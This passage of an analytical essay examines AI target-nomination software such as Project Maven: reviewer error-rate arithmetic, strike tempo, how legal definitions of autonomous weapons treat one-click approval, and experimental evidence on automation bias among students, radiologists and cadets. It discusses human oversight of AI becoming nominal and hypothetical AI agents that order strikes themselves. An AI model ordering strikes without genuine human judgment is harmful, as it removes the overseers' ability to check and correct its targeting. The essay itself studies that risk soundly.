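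An average also doesn't show how people would divide their time. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 decisions are obvious dismissals, such as a burnt-out car, and take ten seconds each. Those take 9,000 of the 72,000 seconds, which leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100 decisions. That might be enough for a real check if the imagery is good. A commander may also take only a minute to approve a target that analysts have already studied for a week.

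Actual campaigns have been much slower than the Army's goal. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 14 an hour. At that rate, 20 reviewers would have 84 minutes for each target, and the military certainly had more than 20 reviewers. But the pace of the strikes varied, and the total excludes nominations that reviewers rejected. Neither the total nor the 72-second figure measures how long anyone spent on a particular target.

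### What a review adds

More time helps only if reviewers use it to reject bad nominations. A simple model shows how much difference they can make. Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of the wrong ones that reviewers reject, and *f* the share of the right ones that they reject by mistake. The wrong targets that get through make up e(1 − c) of all nominations, and the right ones that get through make up (1 − e)(1 − f). So the error rate among approved targets is:

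e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong. (This figure is invented, since the Pentagon doesn't publish the real one.) If reviewers approve everything, *c* and *f* are both zero. Forces attack all 100 wrong targets, and the error rate stays at 10%, just as it would without human review.

Now suppose reviewers catch half of the wrong targets and reject 5% of the right ones. They reject 50 wrong targets and 45 right ones. Of the 905 they approve, 50 are wrong, an error rate of 5.5%. The review prevents 50 mistaken attacks on people or buildings, but 45 lawful targets may escape or need another look.

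Reviewers can reject many targets without checking them well. If they turn down 30% of nominations at random, *c* and *f* are both 30%, and 10% of the approved targets are still wrong. Review lowers the error rate only if people reject a larger share of the wrong targets than of the right ones, so an army that cites its many rejections as proof of careful review has to show that its reviewers did this.

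A second reviewer with the same skill would bring the error rate down to about 3%, but only if the two make their mistakes independently. Two officers who see the same out-of-date label on a building will probably make the same mistake.

In this model, speed can also cancel out the benefit of a good review. If faster software raises the number of nominations from 1,000 to 5,000 and reviewers still catch half of the wrong ones, they approve 250 wrong targets, compared with 100 from the original 1,000 nominations with no review. The error rate nearly halves, but forces attack two and a half times as many wrong targets. In practice, *c* would probably fall too, because reviewers would have a fifth of the time for each nomination.

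Better software would help. Cutting *e* from 10% to 5% lowers the error rate slightly more than the review in the example does. But people may check accurate software less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the software's error rate halves and its users stop checking, 5% of approved targets are wrong, almost the same as the 5.5% before the improvement.

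The model counts every error equally, although mistakenly striking a hospital is worse than mistakenly striking an empty shed. It also leaves out enemies that the software never flags and attacks that people make against the software's recommendation. For example, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as an airliner.

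### The case for speed

If software does in a minute what used to take an analyst an hour, the analyst could spend the other 59 minutes on doubtful cases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make this point about planning ammunition deliveries, where staff could use the saved time either to respond faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. Commanders have the same choice in targeting.

A slow process also causes errors. The US military takes 72 hours to plan a day of air strikes, and staff have done much of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides. Suppose staff move a building from the target list to the no-strike list because of new information, but a planner at another headquarters is still using yesterday's copy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such mix-ups can lead to civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. A shared system with one current list would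 prevent most of these mix-ups. Faster planning also leaves less time for the facts to change.

Slow targeting can also get soldiers killed. A rocket launcher that takes an hour to find and hit can keep firing for that hour. In Somalia, Manson said, one of Maven's early algorithms spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. The detection could have saved the lives of troops approaching those bushes. Without software, some intelligence gets no human attention. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images.

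Manual targeting can also lead to mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, both of which happened before Project Maven existed.

### Where the saved time went

Some evidence suggests that soldiers do question the software. Probasco found that operators switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped. On another occasion, soldiers saw that a change in the weather was hurting an algorithm's performance and worked with the developers to improve it. These users had enough information and authority to notice a problem and act on it. But they were checking the tool as a whole, which is easier than noticing one bad nomination from a tool that usually works.

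Most of the public evidence is about the number of targets. The Pentagon's chief AI officer presented the 13,000 targets in 38 days as an achievement of "AI at scale", according to Harper. CSIS says the first day of that war, with more than 1,000 targets, saw a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It also says the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but gives no error rates to support this. Manson, by contrast, thinks the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding, GZERO Media reports. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

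Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want the military to use more of this software, list the same danger among its risks. Leaders who see how quickly it moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgments require. Officers may also stop double-checking because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything".

Software that detects more objects also creates decisions that people would not otherwise have faced. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American analysts had missed, according to Manson's book, as recounted in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never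 released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion about the men inside it.

Figures from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, cover more than single cases but are hard to interpret. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, counted 64 alleged US strikes there in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. Its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

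These numbers don't show that Maven caused the deaths. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before, which might explain the whole increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, and the early algorithms worked so badly that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them for a while. But if the software had freed analysts to check targets more carefully, and they had done so, one might expect the share of strikes that harmed civilians to have fallen. Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced harm.

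The public record shows that commanders used much of the saved time to handle more targets with fewer people, but it contains no comparable evidence that they spent longer on difficult targets. They may have done so without any public record of it, since the military has little reason to publicize strikes it decided against. Manson told Hendrix that outsiders could judge the vetting only if the military disclosed how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to confirm each target. The military does not appear to have published either figure.

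## Whether approving a machine's target counts as selecting it

In a hypothetical strike, software searches data on 40,000 buildings in a city and flags one as an ammunition store. The attack needs only one officer's approval. The officer sees the building's location, a satellite image, a short summary of the evidence and a confidence score, and approves the attack after about a minute. An uncrewed aircraft that staff have already assigned then releases a guided bomb, which flies to the building's coordinates.

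### One strike under four definitions

None of the main definitions treats this strike as autonomous. The company ban in the table is Anthropic's, as its chief executive described it.

| Definition | Result | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous at most | "selected by an operator" |
| Company ban on fully autonomous weapons | Not covered | humans out of the loop "entirely" |
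| UN working text, June 2026 | Not covered | "without intervention by a human"; people determine "the specific target" |
| ICRC | Not covered | "without human intervention" |

Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a munition that flies to coordinates fixed in advance, like the bomb in this strike, cannot select a target. The software searched for the target, but it cannot attack anything. Sari puts decision-support software outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because at least one human decision, in this case the officer's click, separates its output from the use of force.

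The software alone is probably outside the directive's scope because it isn't a weapon system. If the software, aircraft and bomb count as one weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous because the officer decides whether to attack. The Department of Defense defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system. The officer probably qualifies in this example because the click releases the bomb. In many real strikes, an aircrew would release it, and the crew could meet the definition while knowing nothing about the building except its coordinates.

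The ICRC's definition comes closest to covering the strike. According to Sari, the ICRC explained in 2015 that selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. By that account, the software did all the selecting, and the strike falls outside the definition only because the machine did not also attack without a person.

The UN definition depends on what a system is capable of, and a change of settings might let the aircraft attack without the click. If so, the strike would be exempt from the definition only because a person had determined the specific target.

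None of these results depends on how long the officer looked or what was on the screen.

### What the officer chose

To select normally means to pick something out from alternatives. The software compared 40,000 buildings, while the officer could only accept or reject the one it offered, so in that sense the software did most of the selecting. The researcher Heather Roff raised this ambiguity in the Pentagon's definition, asking, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" (Conn, 2016, *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*).

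Sari distinguishes identification from selection. Identifying a thing means producing information about it and giving it a status, such as "ammunition store". Selecting it, in the narrow sense, means committing to attack it rather than do something else. The International Criminal Court used the word similarly in its 2019 judgment against the Congolese rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda, where it described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack".

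Under the narrow meaning, the officer selected the building, because nothing would have happened to it without the click. This meaning fits the rules better than the everyday one, since the directive expressly lets software find and suggest targets. But it also allows a person to select a building while knowing almost nothing about it.

The approval may not be the only check. In the NATO process that Sari describes, a planned target goes onto a candidate list, through a legal and intelligence review, and then onto a prioritised list. The crew must then positively identify it before attacking. A one-minute approval at the end of these steps could be sound. For a target that turns up unexpectedly, that minute may be most of the review it gets.

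### Changing one fact at a time

| Change to the strike | Directive 3000.09 | Company ban | UN working text | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click approves 50 listed buildings | Semi-autonomous at most | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Strike goes ahead unless someone objects | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Officer approves a category of building | Autonomous | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
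| AI agent also assigns the weapon, officer approves the package | Semi-autonomous at most | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI agent assigns the weapon and orders the strike | Autonomous, but arguable | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |

**Bulk approval.** An officer who approves 50 buildings in a minute has 1.2 seconds for each. But every address was on the list when the officer clicked, so the answers probably stay the same. The answer is least certain under the UN text, because it is debatable whether someone who never opened the list "determined" the targets on it.

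The answers reverse if the software can add targets after the officer approves the list. If the officer approves "today's list" at eight in the morning and the software adds a building at noon, no person has selected that building. A strike on it is autonomous under the directive, the UN text and the ICRC's definition, and the company ban probably covers it too.

**Approval by default.** If the strike goes ahead after 60 seconds unless the officer objects, the system can select and engage targets without further input, so it is autonomous under the directive, and operator-supervised if the officer can stop it in time. It also needs the senior review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defensive uses. The UN and ICRC answers also change, since staying silent isn't intervening in any normal sense. A government could argue that an officer who let the timer run out had determined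 the target, but the same argument would apply to an officer who had left the room. The company ban probably doesn't apply, because an officer who can stop the strike is not entirely out of the loop.

These results can look perverse, because a strike stays out of the autonomous category when an officer clicks "approve" without reading anything, but falls into it when an officer studies the evidence for the full minute, agrees with it and lets the timer run out. Still, requiring a click prevents the attack if the officer faints or the network fails, whereas a system that needs an objection to stop it would go ahead.

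An officer might approve strikes on a category of target, such as any building in the district that fighters have launched rockets from that day, and leave the software to find the buildings. Under both the directive and the UN text, choosing a category doesn't count as choosing a target, so the strikes are autonomous. The company ban probably applies too, though the Pentagon could argue that the officer was involved at the start.

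An army could avoid this result by having a junior soldier click on each building that the software matches to the category. The strikes would again count as semi-autonomous, even if the soldier had no authority to question the category and no way to check the match.

**An AI agent that assigns the weapon.** AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Just Security quotes the company Scale AI on "agentic warfare", in which such systems would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions". It says it is unclear where these systems would fit in the Pentagon's categories.

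In the simplest case, the agent finds the building, chooses the aircraft and bomb, sets the time and presents the plan to the officer. This doesn't change the system's classification, because the definitions depend on who selects the *target*, and the directive lets software in a semi-autonomous weapon time the shot. But the officer now has more to judge in the same minute. The choice of weapon affects whether the strike is lawful, because a heavier bomb may wreck the flats next door.

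If the agent orders the strike itself, the strike should count as autonomous. But a lawyer could argue that the directive does not cover it, because the bomb does not select its target and the agent that does is not a weapon. US Army regulations, which Sari quotes, define a weapon system as the weapon combined with "those components required for its operation". The agent is not required, since a person could type in the bomb's coordinates.

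That reading is probably wrong, because it would let anyone escape the rules by moving an autonomous weapon's software onto a server. The UN text is better here because it treats a weapon and the components that work with it as one system, and Sari notes that any part of that system may select the target.

An officer may also approve an agent's plan instead of a target. If the plan lists addresses, approving it is bulk approval. If the plan's aim is to cut off a brigade's ammunition and the agent picks the buildings later, the officer has approved an objective, which is broader than a category. If several agents and staff sections revise the plan, it may be impossible to identify when anyone selected a particular building. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* calls this "distributed agency" and argues that it raises basic legal and ethical problems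 that go beyond the design of any one interface.

### The loophole argument

Critics see a loophole in these definitions. Limits on autonomous weapons are meant largely to ensure that a person judges whether an attack is lawful, but the definitions require only that a person acts, so an army can meet them by having someone press a button.

Roff made a related objection to the phrase "in the loop". People will always decide to use these systems, and nobody expects an aircraft to leave its hangar and go to war on its own initiative. We can therefore always point to a human somewhere, but doing so tells us little about what is wrong with a system.

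The Pentagon's rules give designers a reason to add an approval button. If a system attacks buildings unless an officer objects, it needs senior review. If its designers remove that mode and require the officer to click before it attacks, it no longer does, even though the software is otherwise the same and the officer is just as rushed.

The legal scholar Dan Saxon made an early version of the argument, writing that the line between the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and autonomous categories was becoming "a distinction without a difference" (Saxon (2016), in *A human touch*). He cited an American anti-ship missile, classed as semi-autonomous, that can fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. He also predicted that the speed of the technology would eventually make the standard of appropriate human judgment ineffective.

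Saxon's example is about what a weapon does after launch. Article 36 (2025) discusses a problem closer to that of the officer at the screen, warning that automation bias threatens meaningful control and risks "nominal human decision-making". Blanchard and Bruun make the same point about decision-support software, and call the extreme case a de facto autonomous weapon.

Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) adds that scholars have paid comparatively little attention to this software. *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* (Opinio Juris, 2024) similarly says that a focus on autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI. This neglect is weak evidence of a loophole, though, because governments may have left the software out on purpose.

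Sari's analysis of the duty to verify a target gives the critics a more precise argument, although he applies it to autonomous weapons and not to decision support. He divides the duty into four parts:

- gathering information
- assessing how reliable it is
- deciding whether the thing is a military objective
- establishing which particular thing it is.

In the hypothetical strike, the software gathers the information and supplies the coordinates. The officer can decide in seconds that an ammunition store is a military objective, but a minute is rarely enough to find out whether the two reports of ammunition came from the same informant. Unless an analyst has already checked this, the officer approves the strike before anyone has assessed the evidence for it.

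### Judging in advance

Defenders of the current definitions can answer that the important judgment happened earlier. A commander might allow strikes only where two sources agree and the software's confidence is above 90%. The commander might also know from testing that 5% of such nominations are wrong, and accept that rate. The officer then only has to check that the building meets the criteria.

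The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks, supports this approach. Its test is whether an attack matches what the commander and operator intended, not whether someone controlled each step. This is sensible up to a point, because armies depend on orders set in advance and a well-tested rule may do better than a tired officer.

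An overall error rate can hide large differences between kinds of target, however. Suppose the software nominates 900 isolated depots and gets 1% wrong, and nominates 100 buildings in crowded streets and gets 41% wrong. That is 9 mistakes in the first group and 41 in the second, or 50 in 1,000, which matches the 5% that the commander accepted. A commander who saw only the 5% would not know how much higher the error rate was in crowded streets.

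Even an accurate rate for each kind of building doesn't identify which nominations are wrong. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object chosen for attack, so it can't be fully met until someone or something has identified that target. Facts can also change between approval and attack. The American paper concedes that a strike on an authorised target could be "unintended" if, for example, the two sides had agreed a ceasefire in the meantime.

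The reply would also justify removing the officer. If criteria and an accepted error rate were enough, the commander could approve the category and no one would need to review individual targets. That may be defensible in some cases, but the directive, the UN text and the ICRC's definition all classify a weapon used this way as autonomous. Anyone who relies on this reply is therefore defending an autonomous weapon, and has not shown that the officer's click adds any judgment.

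### The law applies whatever the tool

States that oppose new rules often reply that existing law already covers the officer who approves a strike, and they are right. An officer who approves one without making feasible checks may break the law whether software or a colleague nominated the target.

Some policies also apply to AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. The Pentagon's AI ethics principles call on personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO's principles use the same phrase, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The word "loophole" is therefore misleading if it implies that nominal approval makes an unlawful strike lawful.

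But the law of war applies to autonomous weapons too, and the Pentagon still thought they needed special rules. That law mostly governs particular attacks, and investigators may not examine an attack until long afterwards, if at all. People can also easily dispute which checks were "feasible". Testing and senior review, by contrast, happen before anyone uses the weapon.

In the hypothetical strike, the directive requires rigorous testing and a legal review for the wrong component. The bomb needs both if it counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it only flies where someone sends it. The software that picked the building may need neither under the directive. Other Pentagon rules may require tests of the software, but not because of its category.

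### Where intelligence work ends

The most persuasive reply is that a definition of autonomous weapons covering all software with some influence on targeting would be too broad. Almost everything an intelligence staff uses affects which targets it finds, including cameras, maps and translation programs.

In 2019 the UN experts listed autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target as an essential characteristic. Because of the "or", a program that only recognises tanks in photographs would arguably qualify. Sari also quotes a UN draft from August 2024 that included systems able to "support the accomplishment of these tasks". Read literally, those words might have covered satellite cameras as well as targeting software. The November draft left them out. Limits on everything that supports targeting could deprive armies of tools that help them avoid harming civilians.

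This is a good argument against stretching the definition of an autonomous weapon, but a much weaker one against a separate rule for software that nominates targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats intelligence processing, target nomination and autonomous weapons as separate uses with their own problems, so regulators don't have to choose between covering all military AI and covering only weapons. An analyst still has to interpret a phone call that software has translated, but when software proposes bombing the caller's house, the officer starts with a conclusion and has to find a reason to reject it.

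The boundary would be somewhat unclear, because an army could call its nominations "leads" and claim that the software only processes intelligence. A rule would have to depend on how people use the output, so a list would count as nominating targets if staff routinely attack what appears on it. A Senate bill that NOTUS describes is similar in that it would restrict the use of AI to plan attacks without calling the software a weapon. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define them.

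These replies narrow the loophole argument but do not refute it. The officer who approves the building does select it in the sense that the directive and the UN text use, and a careless approval does not turn the software into an autonomous weapon. But the critics are right that classifying the software as non-autonomous is no evidence that anyone judged the target. A government that cites the approval as proof of human judgment still has to show that the review was more than nominal.

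## How well people check a machine's advice

How often people notice a machine's mistakes partly determines whether an officer's approval of a target is more than nominal. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1990s, mostly with students, pilots and doctors. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, leads to two kinds of mistake. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to bomb a misidentified house. They make an omission error when they miss something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a school that the software left off the map. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is correct.

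### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants, traces part of automation bias to people's habit of spending as little mental effort as they can. Accepting a machine's answer saves the effort of checking it, so the harder an answer is to verify, the more tempting it is to accept. An analyst can check the label on a picture of a truck at a glance, but might need an afternoon to properly check software's decision to flag a man because his movements resemble a fighter's.

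People also anchor on a machine's answer, meaning they start from it and adjust too little. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, people judged whether a defendant was guilty. Those who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. An officer reviewing a nomination is in the same position, because the officer sees the software's conclusion first.

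People also pay less attention when a machine monitors something for them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, identifies attention as central to automation bias. Measurements of where radiologists look support this. When an AI wrongly marked breast scans that showed cancer as clear, radiologists spent less time looking at those scans, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

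Looking at the evidence doesn't always help, because people can see what they expect to see. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they often "remembered" confirming signals that had never appeared. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people don't consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Giving reviewers more time could help with the weak form, but it's less clear that it would help with the strong one.

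Accurate machines are especially hard to check because their errors are rare. Suppose a proper check of one nomination takes five minutes. If one nomination in ten is wrong, a reviewer who checks them all will see a wrong one about every 50 minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, the wait is more than eight hours, or about a full shift. A reviewer who spends that shift confirming correct nominations comes to see checking as pointless and gets little practice at recognising bad ones.

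This may be why consistently accurate aids led to more automation-bias errors in the research that Kahn and colleagues cite. A low error rate in testing is a poor reason to expect people to catch the remaining errors. Inaccurate software isn't safer, though, because it leaves more errors to catch.

### Eighty students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that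 the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map never were.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

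Even so, the aid improved students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about cockpit design, but a pilot might reasonably accept that tradeoff if all the mistakes were equally serious. Mistakes in targeting are not equally serious, and six more attacks on the wrong buildings would be a lot of harm to accept for eleven more on the right ones.

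The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but on average they guessed about 82%. So warning officers that software makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

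In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Having students work in pairs, showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and telling students in training that they *must* verify did not significantly reduce either kind of error. Students taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 of six compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as the others.

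The second person's failure matters for armies that rely on two signatures. The result isn't conclusive, because the co-pilots in this experiment were also doing multiplication problems. Two officers might perform better if they had no other work, though real staff officers usually do.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Professionals doing their own job are a better guide than students, who have little at stake and no expertise. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans and assign each one a category on a standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

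| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, says in its press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. Experience helped a good deal, but even these radiologists misread more than half of the scans that the AI had labelled wrongly.

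The drop probably overstates the harm of the wrong suggestions. The table compares scans with right and wrong suggestions, and has no score for radiologists working alone. Right suggestions presumably raised the scores in the first column, and some scans would have fooled people anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions. Still, a fall of 60 percentage points is too large for these limitations to explain fully. Romeo and Conti describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Bond and colleagues, in which doctors read heart traces. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among trainee heart specialists and from 86% to 27% among other doctors.

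*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like their usual work. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. The survey suggests that these workers may have had no reason to check the advice, which is plausible but can't explain the radiologists' results.

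Some researchers think experts mostly accept advice that agrees with what they already believe. Selten and colleagues tested 124 police officers and found this pattern instead of automation bias. In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on whether to end teachers' contracts, people were more inclined to follow a low score when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it sounded Dutch. If the same is true of targeting, an officer who expects to find fighters in a district will question a target nominated there less than one nominated elsewhere. The officer might reject many nominations and still miss the errors that match their own assumptions.

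These results don't give a single rate at which people miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps ten earlier reviews, finds that they use terms inconsistently and cautions that frequent discussion of a bias doesn't show how common it is.

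### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

Most of these experiments don't concern war, but the one in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) does. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In the five easier real rounds, the features were partly hidden, but people could still work out the answer. In the five harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

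After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, regardless of the description.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and experts trust it about the right amount.

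The data support only part of that account. They show who defers to an AI but not who defers too much, because the curve includes every changed answer, and changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice was right. The experts' 16% could be about right or too low. The differences are also fairly small, since even at the peak people kept their first answer three times out of four.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public, arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Kahn and Horowitz later tested that assumption, and it appears to be wrong.

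### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
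| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which that advice was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed their answer, according to the paper's tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, according to its text | 11.6% | 6.5% |

The 9.0% for civilians and 3.9% for cadets seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Four of the nine versions of each round had AI advice, so 702 people with five easier rounds each should produce about 1,560 such rounds, and the paper reports 1,592. People can follow wrong advice only when they receive it, so the better figures are 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, from a model limited to wrong advice. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half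 as often as civilians.

The difference between civilians and cadets may be larger than it looks. To follow wrong advice in this experiment, people had to give up a right answer. If practice scores are a rough guide, civilians' first answers were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and cadets' about 77%. Civilians would then have given up a right answer in about 35% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it (18.2 divided by 52), and cadets in about 11%. These are estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

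The figures for rejecting right advice are less trustworthy. About half of all the advice was right, so rejecting right advice in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting about 90% of it, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes rounds in which someone's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. If so, the paper hasn't shown that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, as it concludes, or that cadets and civilians were equally prone to algorithm aversion.

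The paper's text and tables also give different rates for how often people changed their answers, and the paper doesn't explain why. The tables leave out rounds without advice, but including them would lower the civilian figure only from 23% to about 20%. The text may count only changes after either right or wrong advice, but not both, which would roughly halve the rates because the two kinds were about equally common. In both versions, cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as civilians did.

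Kahn and colleagues have some evidence for their conclusion that the cadets were better calibrated than civilians, meaning that their trust more closely matched the adviser's reliability. According to the figures in the paper's text, cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% of those from one still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two advisers. Cadets were also more sceptical than civilians that AI is more accurate than people, though they found it more exciting.

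But good calibration means accepting right advice as well as resisting wrong advice, and the experiment doesn't reliably measure how often cadets accepted right advice. Cadets who were just more confident in their first answers would also have followed wrong advice less often. The paper's model adjusts for practice scores, so skill alone is an unlikely explanation, but the researchers concede that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

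The conditions were also very different from those in a targeting cell. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets earned a few bonus points for completing it, whether or not they answered correctly. Nobody was tired, under fire, responsible for a real strike or facing a queue of other work. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The experiment couldn't measure omission errors, because every participant had to look at every picture.

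The two groups differed in more than military training. The cadets were at an American academy and 72% of them were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely used in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the timing hardly matters because identifying the aircraft in the pictures requires no knowledge of technology. That's true, but such knowledge can still affect how willing people are to believe an AI. The researchers say they can't prove that training caused the difference in the groups' results.

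The result is still encouraging because it suggests that automation bias isn't a fixed human trait and that officers may resist it better than the public does, at least when they can see the evidence for themselves.

### What helps people check

Romeo and Conti find the strongest evidence for measures that make people think before they accept an answer. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some people had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. All these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who were simply given an explanation with the advice. They also liked the system less, because it was more work. An army that chooses software based on what its users prefer may therefore choose software whose advice they check least.

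Having people decide before they see the machine's advice doesn't fully solve the problem. Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who made their own diagnosis first sometimes stuck to it too stubbornly, and sometimes trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them.

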